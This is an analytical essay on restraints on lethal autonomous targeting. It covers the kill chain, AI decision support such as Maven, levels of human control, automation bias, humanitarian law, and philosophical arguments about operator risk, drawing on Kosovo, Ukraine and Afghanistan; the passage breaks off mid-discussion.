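# Restraints on lethal autonomous targeting: operator risk, human approval and limits written into machines

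## How an attack is decided and where restraint can enter

Lethal autonomous targeting means letting machines find, select and attack people or military objects with little or no human involvement at the moment of attack. A few weapons have done this for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, software has come to do much of the work before a shot, whether a person or a machine fires it. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, U.S. forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first twenty-four hours and more than 13,000 in thirty-eight days. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan gives those figures in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) and describes the Maven Smart System as central to the campaign. This program, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources to identify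 and rank targets.

Governments, lawyers and engineers have proposed many restraints on autonomous weapons. A person might have to approve each attack, a weapon might work only inside a fixed area or only against tanks, or programmers might write limits into the code. An older kind of restraint depends on the person who kills, who may die, be punished or have to look at what he did. These risks don't apply to a machine. The hard question about autonomous targeting is whether anyone can turn a restraint that depended on personal risk into a rule for a machine.

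### One attack, step by step

At about two in the afternoon on 7 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, somebody supposedly saw Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Benitez (2017) recounts in *It's About Time* that commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber to strike at 2:48. By three o'clock the strike had left a large crater. Maven did not yet exist, so the hour between sighting and explosion is a fair baseline for how quickly people could attack without it.

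In *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force divides an unplanned attack like this one into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. Planned attacks involve essentially the same work, done more slowly, with detailed work usually starting about three days ahead.

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. In Baghdad it was a reported sighting. Maven started in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and it now also scans satellite feeds for troop movements. It draws on more than 150 data sources. A spokesman for Central Command, the U.S. headquarters for the Middle East, said that AI does the initial screening while analysts concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to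 speed Iran operations*). People still choose what the sensors should look for. But an analyst who reads only what the software passes on can reject a false detection and is unlikely to notice a target the software missed.

Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. The Air Force asks for up to three levels of identification: friend, foe or neutral; the type of vehicle or platform; and, where possible, its intent. Software helps by fusing sensor readings, imagery and intelligence reports into one picture. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) warns that this fusion can displace human judgement well before the final approval. That seems right about the order of events, since an officer who approves an attack on a "command post" relies on the person or system that labelled it as one.

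Tracking keeps the target in view until the attack. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to identify it again. They can also use recorded data to trace a vehicle back to the camp it came from.

The decision to attack is made in the target step, which can take the longest. Staff check the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force), the law of war and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. The Air Force wants the command post with the best information to have the authority to attack, though for some sensitive targets that authority lies above the commander of the whole force. Software now helps with most of this work. In a demonstration that Newsmax describes, a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighing the available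 forces and offering a commander options. Another Palantir program can search data for signs of civilians near a target, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, though this does not by itself show that the software was the cause.

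The next step is launch, which the Air Force calls engagement. Somebody confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. A crew can still refuse or break off the attack. The chain can be shorter when the aircraft that detects the target is armed, because the Air Force accepts that the last steps may then go ahead without a lengthy approval process. An autonomous weapon shortens the chain further, because it carries out every step from detection to firing within the area and period its user has set.

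Last, sensors gather information on what the attack did, and commanders decide whether to strike again. Decision-support software is used here too, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and watches over the law of armed conflict. Assessment is difficult. The crater in Baghdad did not prove who was underneath, and American troops captured Saddam Hussein alive eight months later. On the first day of the Iran war, U.S. forces bombed a school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, by the count in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Four and a half months later, the Department of Defense had issued no official statement, so there was no official account of which step had failed or what part software had played.

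In 2003 people could already hit a fleeting target within an hour, so the larger change since then is in volume. According to figures cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a U.S. Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. After three weeks the Iran campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes around the clock. Teams work in parallel, so this rate doesn't measure how long anyone thought about a given strike, but there are far fewer people per target who might raise a doubt. Former officials told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

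### In, on and out of the loop

Maven is a targeting decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that militaries have had decision-support programs since the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. A lethal autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. Anews reported in November 2026 that the states meeting in Geneva were still divided over how to regulate such weapons.

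An autonomous weapon differs from decision support in how little its user knows about the attack when switching it on. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes a user who has a target profile, the set of sensor readings or data that the system treats as marking a target. The profile might fit a certain type of armoured vehicle. The user also knows the search area and the time limit, but not which vehicle the weapon will hit, or where or when. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. Air-defence weapons can be autonomous and run on simple fixed rules, as the ICRC notes, while Maven contains a large language model and is still decision support as long as a person decides.

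Three phrases describe where the person stands.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. Sentry guns, for example, may pick out an intruder by themselves, but as far as the ICRC knew in 2018, every one in service still needed a person to authorise the shot remotely.

With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. The standard example is the close-in gun that defends a warship against missiles, versions of which are used by more than two dozen militaries. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that an operator normally picks the targets. If too many missiles arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode, in which the computer picks the targets and fires, and can stop it with an override switch. The human can therefore move from in the loop to on the loop during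 a single engagement.

When a human is out of the loop, no one approves the attack after the weapon is activated, and no one is in a position to stop it. Israel's Harpy missile is close to a pure example. It circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then destroys the radar. Horowitz observes that it will do so whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school.

Some weapons fall between these categories. A pilot who launches an AMRAAM, a long-range air-to-air missile, chooses the target from radar data, and the missile then guides itself to it. Horowitz does not count the missile as autonomous, because a person chose the target.

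The phrases also leave out how much time a person has to act. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compare two hypothetical weapons that choose their own targets within limits a person has set. The first is classed as out of the loop because nobody can override it. The second is classed as on the loop because a supervisor can override it, but only within a very short time. If the supervisor cannot take in the situation in that time, the difference is mostly one of labels. Approval has the same weakness, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make oversight more formal than meaningful.

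Even with enough time, a person may follow a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without adequate checking. Kahn and her co-authors tested for this bias with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds per scenario to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI or a supposed human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. These shares understate the bias because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 18 and 8 per cent.

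That is decent evidence that trained people can resist a bad recommendation, though sorting pictures for a little course credit is quite different from approving strikes through a night shift. The design also could not detect the opposite error, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The cadets did no better than the public at accepting good advice. Both groups kept their own answer against a correct recommendation in roughly 45 per cent of trials, but Kahn and colleagues admit that this measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first guess.

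### What the law asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all these systems already. Three of its rules govern the choice of a target.

The rule of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects, and so to tell them from civilians and civilian objects. This may be fairly mechanical when the target is a radar. It is harder with people, because a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack at that moment, while still wearing the same uniform. For this reason, the ICRC thought it highly doubtful in 2018 that anyone could program a weapon to recognise "enemy combatants".

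Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. In Baghdad this meant weighing the possible death of a head of state against the probable deaths of people who lived nearby. Both are forecasts, and they have no common unit of measurement. Software can help with one part of the comparison, such as estimating how many people are in a building, but deciding whether the harm is excessive requires judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the weighing of civilian harm among the decisions that militaries are now bringing AI into.

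Precautions are the steps an attacker must take where feasible: checking the target, choosing a weapon or time that endangers fewer civilians, warning them if circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The word "feasible" leaves open how much delay and danger to its own side a force must accept to protect civilians.

These duties fall on people. The ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. The law does not require the responsible person to be in any danger.

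### Four kinds of restraint

Restraints on targeting differ in who or what does the restraining, and they enter the chain at different points.

- **Approval or supervision by a person.** Somebody must say yes before the attack, or can say no while it is under way. This acts late, at the target and engage steps, and depends on that person having time, information and the will to refuse.
- **Limits on targets, time and place.** The user may activate the weapon only against certain objects, in a certain area, for a certain period. A no-strike list does similar work for human crews. Such limits hold even if nobody is watching at the moment of attack, but somebody must foresee what will wander into the area.
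- **Limits coded into the machine.** The software withholds fire when a condition fails, for instance if the aim point lies too close to a hospital on its map. Engineers write the limit long before the war in which it applies, and it can be no better than the map.
- **Costs borne by a person.** Someone stands to lose life, liberty, rank or peace of mind if the attack goes wrong. Horowitz suggests that holding commanders accountable for what an autonomous weapon does would give them a strong incentive to use it only where they trust it.

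Real systems combine these restraints. A ship's gun in automatic mode, for example, has a supervisor and is limited to a narrow class of targets, and it is hard to say how much each restraint contributes to people's acceptance of it.

### What the shooter's own danger might do

Operator exposure is the physical danger a person faces while using a weapon. It is one of the burdens in the last group, and for most of history almost every attack involved it. An exposure-based restraint is a norm or rule that makes permission to use force, or the care required when using it, depend on operator exposure. There are at least three accounts of how exposure might restrain the use of force.

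According to one moral account, soldiers may kill one another because each threatens the other, so killing in war is a kind of mutual self-defence. If only one side is in danger, the other side's licence to kill comes into doubt.

A more practical account is that personal risk makes people reluctant to attack. Soldiers who may die in an assault have a reason to ask whether it is necessary, as does a government deciding on a war in which it expects to lose soldiers. Horowitz records the worry that drones make war too "easy" for political leaders. He adds that people had the same fear about artillery and crewed aircraft, which suggests either that the worry is overdone or that each of those weapons did make war easier.

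In the remaining account, restraint comes from seeing the target. An attacker close enough to be shot can usually see whom he is shooting, and may spare a man who is putting down his weapon or looks about to surrender. The ICRC lists growing physical and psychological distance from the battlefield among the ethical objections to autonomous weapons, because distance may make violence easier or less controlled. Against this, Horowitz cites research in which drone pilots suffered post-traumatic stress at rates similar to those of pilots in the cockpit. Physical distance evidently does not remove the psychological burden, though cockpit pilots are also far from the people they bomb.

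The three conditions do not always occur together. A gun crew within range of enemy artillery is in danger but sees none of its victims, while a drone crew may watch a man closely from complete safety. A rule that restores one condition may therefore not restore the others. Software also reduces exposure to danger for people who still fly. Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit over Iran from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds.

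Danger may also weaken restraint, because frightened people can shoot sooner. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but Kahn and colleagues write that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output in favour of their own wrong judgement. This is a single case, and stress covers more than fear for one's life, but being at risk themselves did not make the crew careful. Horowitz describes a related argument, which he credits to scholars such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that soldiers also kill needlessly out of rage, revenge and fatigue, which machines do not have. Writing in 2016, he thought convincing evidence was hard to gather for either side because most of the weapons in question did not exist yet.

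## Kosovo and the drone crews: does the right to kill depend on risk?

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo, a province with a mostly Albanian population. About 1,100 aircraft were taking part by the end. Shelton (1999), then America's highest-ranking officer, told the Senate in *Kosovo After-Action Review* that there had been more than 38,000 combat sorties and no American or allied combat casualties. According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), the only NATO deaths were two American helicopter pilots killed in a training accident in Albania.

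NATO pilots had orders to stay above 15,000 feet to avoid Yugoslav air defences, according to Quimbee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, a summary for law students. Critics objected that pilots at that height would struggle to tell military targets from civilian ones. The bombing killed 495 civilians, according to CBS News a year later. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that NATO would have killed fewer if it had flown lower and sent in ground troops, though it is hard to say how many fewer. He adds that the victims included Albanians whom NATO had come to protect. A committee of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the campaign and advised against a criminal investigation, but it worked only from documents and never visited the country.

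Kosovo raised the question of whether soldiers must accept danger to spare civilians, which American commanders also faced in Afghanistan ten years later. Some scholars concluded that the right to kill the Serbian soldiers being bombed was also in doubt, because those soldiers, though ordinary military targets, could do very little to harm the people killing them.

"Very little" risk is still some risk. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, said that airmen flew through heavy anti-aircraft fire almost every day and night, and NATO lost two aircraft. The casualty count is a poor measure of the danger the pilots faced, because it records only the outcome, and a pilot setting out in April could not know that everyone would come home in June.

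Remote drone crews are a purer case, because a pilot thousands of kilometres from his target faces no physical danger from it. But Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, point out that drone units flying from forward bases in Afghanistan could come under mortar fire during a mission, and that Ukrainian pilots work close enough to the front to be in almost constant danger. Even a strike flown from another continent may depend on local informants and on bases near the target, as Henriksen and Ringsmose note, so others on the attacking side may be at risk even when the crew is not.

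### Kahn's argument, premise by premise

The legal scholar Paul Kahn (not the Kahn of the West Point experiment) described "the paradox of riskless warfare" in 2002. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* defends a similar argument and sets out its steps.

1. Soldiers do not kill enemy soldiers as a punishment for personal guilt. Most of the people they kill are there because a government sent them.
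2. Soldiers do not answer for the war itself, only for how they fight it. The philosopher Michael Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers, and it means that those on the unjust side have the same right to fight as their opponents.
3. Something else must therefore distinguish killing in war from murder. On this argument it is the danger that each side poses to the other, so that each soldier kills in self-defence.
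4. The same premise explains why soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians or prisoners, who are unarmed and threaten nobody.
5. A force that can kill without danger to itself is not defending itself, so its licence to kill lapses.

Every army tries to reduce the danger to its own soldiers. If the right to kill in war depends on facing risk, an army that eliminates that danger loses the right, even if it obeys every rule about civilians and proportionality.

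Kaempf believes that American forces have come close to this. Between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, while they were overthrowing the Taliban government in Afghanistan, 40 American soldiers died, eight of them in combat. By August 2012, after years of war, 1,961 American service members had died in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq. The argument awkwardly implies that if American forces lacked a licence to kill in the safe opening months, they gained one when insurgents started killing them in larger numbers.

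Kaempf also claims that the legal permission to kill rests on mutual risk, but this claim is weaker. Lazar (2017) cites the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which gives combatants the right to take part directly in hostilities, whatever the origin or cause of the war. That right comes with a person's status as a combatant, and in the passage Lazar cites it does not depend on danger.

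Kahn thought the stronger side should still act, but like a police force. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, explains how much this would change. In war a soldier may attack any enemy combatant, even one asleep in his barracks. Police may use force only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing, and may kill only when somebody's life is in imminent danger. They aim to arrest suspects and put them on trial.

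Simpson sympathizes with Kahn's view but doubts that policing follows from it. If the stronger side started the war unjustly, it has no right to police anyone. Suppose instead that the weaker side is the aggressor and its troops have gathered in a camp near the border. Police may not bomb the camp. They would have to wait for the attack or go in and make arrests, and either would expose them to armed people ready to fight. The stronger side's forces would then be back in danger, when their lack of danger was the whole reason for making them act as police. Simpson also expects a long police action against people who think they are at war to kill more people than a short war would, which is a guess, though a reasonable one.

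He adds that the objection would lose its force if technology enabled enhanced soldiers to make arrests safely. The same should be true of a robot that could capture people. An army with such a robot would have less excuse for killing than one that had to send in a squad.

### Snipers, gunners and the history of safe killing

Kahn's argument looks doubtful when applied to individual shooters. A sniper is in no danger from a man who does not know he is there, and an artillery crew is in no danger from infantry whose weapons cannot reach it. Few people would call the sniper or the crew murderers.

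Some soldiers have still felt uneasy about shooting easy targets. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves described deciding not to shoot an enemy soldier who was taking a bath. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reports that Walzer sympathises with such reluctant shooters but accepts that the rules of war do not require them to hold their fire. Yvonne Chiu, who has collected many of these stories, thinks the reluctant shooters misunderstand war, which does not have to give both sides an equal chance. Sparing easy targets may also prolong a war and so cause more deaths.

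Kaempf can answer part of this, because he applies the condition of mutual risk to the two forces as a whole. The sniper is safe for the moment, but his army is not, and the other side has snipers too. The sniper and the gunner therefore meet the condition, as do many drone pilots. A pilot in Nevada who fires in support of infantry under attack belongs to a force that is in danger. The objection still applies to a whole war fought from safety, whether with drones or with high-flying bombers. The argument thus concerns a kind of war more than a kind of weapon. An army that used autonomous weapons would satisfy the condition only if it also sent its own infantry.

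The political theorist Neil Renic gives a more historical version, which Rebera and Wood summarise. He writes that a warrior's ethical right to kill traditionally rested mainly on his willingness to expose himself to danger. Submarines, sniping and aerial bombing strained this idea, and the armed forces adapted by judging fighters on their professionalism, restraint and obedience to the laws of war. Renic still objects to some drone killing, but his objection concerns whether riskless warfare fits just war theory and does not depend on drone pilots being poor warriors.

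It is unclear whether armies ever followed a norm of shared risk. Ohlin (2016) raises this question in *Remoteness and Reciprocal Risk* and describes the history of modern weaponry as a search for ways to kill with the least danger to the user. Since ancient times, people have often felt that killing from safety is shameful. Greek warriors despised Persian archers, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council of the Catholic Church condemned crossbowmen and archers under threat of anathema. Armies kept using bows, however, and such disapproval has rarely stopped them from killing this way.

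### A dangerous target and a shooter in danger

The argument also conflates the danger the target poses with the danger the shooter faces, though one can exist without the other. Lazar's review essay *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* summarises Walzer's account as holding that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten others' lives. The person they threaten need not be the person who shoots them. A police marksman who kills a gunman to save a hostage is usually quite safe, and nobody holds his safety against him.

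NATO could make a similar argument about Kosovo, where Serbian forces threatened Albanian civilians. A pilot who bombed those forces might have been defending the civilians even if he was in no danger himself. This argument justifies an attack on troops shelling a village much better than an attack on clerks in a Belgrade headquarters. Still, it shows that the right to kill cannot depend only on danger to the shooter.

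Other philosophers base the right to kill on wrongdoing, and so reject the moral equality of soldiers. The best-known account is in McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009). As Simpson describes it, a soldier may kill to defend himself against a lethal threat from someone fighting for an unjust cause. On this account, an invader under fire from defenders has no right to shoot back, even though he is in mortal danger, because he is responsible for an unjust threat and they are not.

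Simpson argues that a version of Kahn's paradox survives even here. Killing an aggressor is justified only to stop a threat, so it is no longer justified if his weapons are too poor to hurt anyone. That seems correct, but an aggressor who can hurt nobody is much rarer than one who cannot reach the pilot above him. Serbian soldiers in 1999 were very dangerous to people in the next village, even though they posed almost no threat to NATO.

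### A duty to keep soldiers safe

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, reaches the opposite conclusion to Kahn's. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Drones protect their crews better than any aircraft with a pilot inside, so Strawser concludes that leaders have a duty to use them.

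Strawser's principle does not refute Kahn, because it covers only acts that are already justified, and Kahn denies that riskless killing is justified. But Strawser does shift the burden of proof. If a drone and a low-flying jet would hit the same target with the same result, anyone who prefers the jet has to explain why the pilot should be put at risk.

Requiring pilots to take risks would sometimes only add harm. Olsthoorn reports that about 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles used over Kosovo in 1999 were "smart", and quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who observed that lower and riskier flying would have made the bombing more precise still. A drone partly removes this trade-off between pilot safety and accuracy, because it can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back detailed pictures. Insisting on a crewed aircraft might endanger both the pilot and the civilians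 below, merely to demonstrate courage.

### Whether safety makes force easier to use

Strawser's condition about not making the world worse allows for the common worry that drones make war too easy for political leaders. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ethics, Technology & War*, Walzer argues that drones carry so little military or political risk that governments are tempted to use them more often and to relax the rules on their use. He accuses the Obama administration of relaxing the rules without public debate in its secret programme of targeted killing.

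Comparing a drone with a jet misses this effect. Olsthoorn notes that the United States used drones in Pakistan and Yemen, where it was not at war and crewed aircraft were out of the question. A drone strike there may have killed fewer bystanders than a bomber would have, but it killed more than if nobody had attacked.

American policy after Vietnam gives some support to the worry. According to Kaempf, the armed forces reorganised around avoiding casualties. The Weinberger Doctrine, a 1980s set of conditions for going to war, treated public support as dependent on low American losses. Fear of losing that support shaped the aims and conduct of the 1991 Gulf War.

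All this is good evidence of what leaders believed about the public, but weaker evidence that lower expected losses caused any particular war, because the wars since 1991 also differed in their aims, length and opponents. Once losses came, they did not quickly end the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which went on for years while thousands of American soldiers died. Casualties may matter most when a government is still deciding whether to start a war, but these cases are not enough to show that.

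Beauchamp and Savulescu, whom Simpson mentions, see a benefit in making force easier to use. They defend drones partly because states would be readier to intervene against atrocities if their own soldiers were safe. In Kosovo, for example, a government unwilling to risk its pilots at low altitude might not have intervened if it had been forced to take that risk.

Protecting one side's soldiers can also change how the other side responds. Henriksen and Ringsmose cite the philosopher Suzanne Killmister, who argues that a state under attack from remote weapons has no enemy soldiers within reach, so it can only surrender, attack civilians in general, or attack the civilians who help to run the weapons. Olsthoorn reports that a Pakistani Taliban commander claimed each drone strike brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had good reason to exaggerate,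 but an army that removes its soldiers from the battlefield may still move some of the danger onto its own civilians.

### Reciprocity without shared danger

Unlike Kahn, Brand (2023) argues specifically against autonomous weapons in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*. Both appeal to reciprocity, but Kahn means shared danger, while Brand means that a moral duty must bind both parties, so that each could make the same demand if they changed places.

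A civilian in a war zone can demand that a soldier not target her, but she must also accept that he could make the same demand if he were the civilian and she carried the gun. Brand takes this idea from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard and argues that the rules of conduct in war rest on such mutual duties.

Brand then argues that two parties can change places, even in thought, only if they are the same sort of being. A machine is not concerned with its own death as a human is, so it cannot take the civilian's place. It therefore cannot be bound by the duty that protects her, and armies may not use it as a combatant. Better software would not change this. Brand goes further than the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, who object to machines that register a person as a collection of data points. A future machine that recognised human beings as such might satisfy Asaro and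 Sparrow.

Brand and Kahn would often disagree about the same attack. A remote drone pilot meets Brand's condition even though he is in no danger, because he is mortal and so can change places with his target. An autonomous gun does not meet it, even if the army that deploys it is losing thousands of soldiers.

Brand admits that a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to defend if they cut casualties by 10 per cent. He answers that military strategy causes most unlawful deaths and rogue soldiers comparatively few, so better strategy could save lives without the machines. That may be true, but it does not explain why an army should not adopt both better strategy and the machines.

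Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves object that armies using cruise missiles and long-range artillery show no respect for their targets either, and that banning these weapons would push armies back into bloodier close-range fighting. Brand replies by citing a Canadian-led United Nations study that attributes the fall in war deaths to smaller-scale fighting and better medical care rather than to long-range artillery. He accepts that using other weapons may breach the moral law too.

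A simpler reply is that a human gunner fires the shell, and he can change places with his target. But a human commander also activates an autonomous weapon. If the weapon is a tool, the duty binds the commander, who meets Brand's condition just as the gunner does. Brand's argument works only if the machine itself counts as a combatant, and the law favours treating it as a tool because legal duties fall on people. In Brand's favour, the commander has handed over more than the gunner has, because he does not know whom the weapon will hit.

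### What should replace courage

The right to kill may not depend on being in danger, but armies have tried for centuries to train soldiers to behave well in danger. Sparrow argues, in Rebera and Wood's summary, that remote pilots have little use for the virtues this training produced. Courage means overcoming fear and loyalty means running risks for one's comrades, but the pilots are not in danger. Killing a person who cannot shoot back seems dishonourable, although Sparrow admits that this intuition is hard to explain. Mercy requires compassion for a particular human being, and a pilot sees only a figure on a screen. The pilot also may not be free to spare anyone, because a team usually decides on the strike.

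Marcus Schulzke argued in 2016 that because remote pilots are safe, armies should give them more and stricter rules than they give infantry. A soldier under fire cannot stop to interpret a complicated rule and may die if he waits, so it would be unfair to expect him to apply it without mistakes. A remote pilot gets proper rest and can wait until he has confirmed a target without putting himself at risk. Rules also make conduct more uniform across a force, and superiors can check whether a pilot followed them without guessing at his character.

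This is an exposure-based restraint, but a milder one than Kahn's. A pilot who is safe keeps his right to kill but loses some of his excuses for killing the wrong person. But waiting can endanger other people, such as troops on the ground whom the target is about to attack.

Rebera and Wood agree that safe operators have fewer excuses, but deny that rules should therefore replace character. They argue that both a rule and a decent soldier's judgement give a clear answer in an easy case. In a hard case the rule needs interpretation, so it only seems clear. If a rule gives a crisp answer to a case that is difficult to judge even with care, that is a reason to distrust the rule.

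They also dispute that rules are easier to check than virtue. They say an investigator can compare conduct either with a rule or with what a virtuous person would have done, and that motives are equally hidden in both cases. This argument is less convincing, because it is much easier to establish whether a pilot fired within 200 metres of a hospital than whether he fired as a merciful person would have.

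In their view, a safe operator needs practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and think well about what to do. They do not claim that this makes hard cases easy. A soldier who must choose between pressing an attack and rescuing a wounded comrade may not find a quick answer in his character or his rulebook. The remote pilot has the advantage of more time to think.

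Their main example comes from Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian drone pilots hunted Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, up and down his trench until he came out, raised his hands and begged them to spare him. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered the crew to take him prisoner, and the Ukrainians guided him to their positions. The pilot who first made contact later said he felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy who had killed Ukrainians.

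Evidently, people can sometimes feel compassion for someone they see only on a screen. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British drone crews, writes in a passage quoted by Olsthoorn that the crew of a fast jet flying low over an enemy may be more emotionally detached than a crew watching through a drone's camera.

We learn less from this example about safety, because Rebera and Wood themselves say that Ukrainian pilots work under constant threat. The pilots were far from their target but still at risk. It is also a single story, and newspapers are more likely to report that pilots spared a man than that they killed one with his hands up.

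The pilots also did not have to go beyond the rules to spare him, because the law already protects a soldier who surrenders. They had difficulty deciding whether this man was surrendering, which the rule did not settle. The case therefore supports Rebera and Wood better as an example of judgement than of mercy.

### Rules without character

Rebera and Wood write mostly about soldiers, and they recommend better training. Their argument helps to show what an autonomous weapon would lack, since it cannot rely on character when its rules do not cover a situation. The argument does not rule out such weapons.

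In their account, good character helps a soldier recognise the right action and then motivates him to carry it out. A machine doesn't need the second kind of help, because it has no fear or anger to overcome. But someone still has to recognise the right action. Engineers can try to do this in advance, by deciding which sensor readings count as a surrender, or the weapon can pass the decision to a person during the attack.

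Anitin's case shows how much a written rule might achieve. Suppose engineers had programmed a weapon never to attack a person with raised hands. It would have spared him even if nobody felt sorry for him. It would also have spared a man who raised his hands as a trick. An army might accept that, since an attack on the weapon could at worst destroy equipment. Schulzke's reasoning applies even better to a machine than to a remote pilot. The machine has no life to lose by waiting, so its makers can hold it to a stricter rule than they could fairly impose on any soldier. The rule may put nearby troops at risk, though, and an enemy who learned of it could exploit it.

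The harder cases are those the engineers did not think of. A wounded man may be unable to lift his arms. Another may drop his rifle and walk towards the weapon, or wave a shirt from inside the trench. A general order to hold fire when in doubt would not protect a surrendering man if the system had classified him as a fighter with high confidence.

Schulzke values rules partly because they make people act alike, and copies of one program act more alike than any group of pilots. This uniformity is an advantage if the rule is good, but if the rule has a gap, every copy has it, whereas one pilot in a group of fifty might hesitate.

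The people around a machine therefore have to supply the judgement it lacks. Rebera and Wood want soldiers who work with AI to practise "epistemic vigilance", staying alert to the limits of their tools and neither trusting nor dismissing a recommendation too readily. With a weapon that acts without approval, a commander has to exercise that vigilance before the attack, when he decides whether the weapon's rules suit the place where he will switch it on. He can do this fairly well for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, because missiles cannot surrender and look much alike. For a weapon used against a trench full of frightened conscripts, he would have to foresee how each of them might try to surrender.

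## Afghanistan, 2009: an order to accept more risk

Schulzke wants stricter rules for drone pilots because waiting does not endanger them. Ten years after Kosovo, an American general in Afghanistan also imposed stricter rules, but on soldiers who were under fire.

On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan (ISAF), issued a tactical directive, a standing order on how his troops should use force. In a passage quoted in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017), he recognised that disciplined use of force "entails risk to our troops". But he argued that excessive force would alienate Afghans and so create far greater risks.

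Two months earlier, aircraft supporting coalition and Afghan troops in a firefight in Farah province had killed many civilians (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*). *New Directive on Air Strikes* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) gives a death toll of at least 26. American investigators concluded that the strikes were lawful but still recommended that troops put avoiding civilian casualties first unless they faced a direct or imminent threat. McChrystal was therefore asking for more restraint than the investigators thought the law required.

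### What the order restricted

ISAF published only parts of the directive. The main restriction was on close air support, meaning air attacks on enemies near friendly troops. Commanders had to "scrutinize and limit" its use against residential compounds and other places where it was likely to kill civilians. Garamone reports that they could bomb a compound only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in one, a unit could break contact and wait them out. McChrystal also left house searches to Afghan forces and barred ISAF troops from entering or firing on mosques except in self-defence.

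Suppose gunmen on a roof are shooting at a patrol that does not know whether families are inside the building. Before the directive, the patrol could have pulled back and called in an airstrike. Under the directive, it would normally have to move closer or leave. Moving closer puts the soldiers in more danger immediately. Leaving is safer that day, but the gunmen survive and can attack again.

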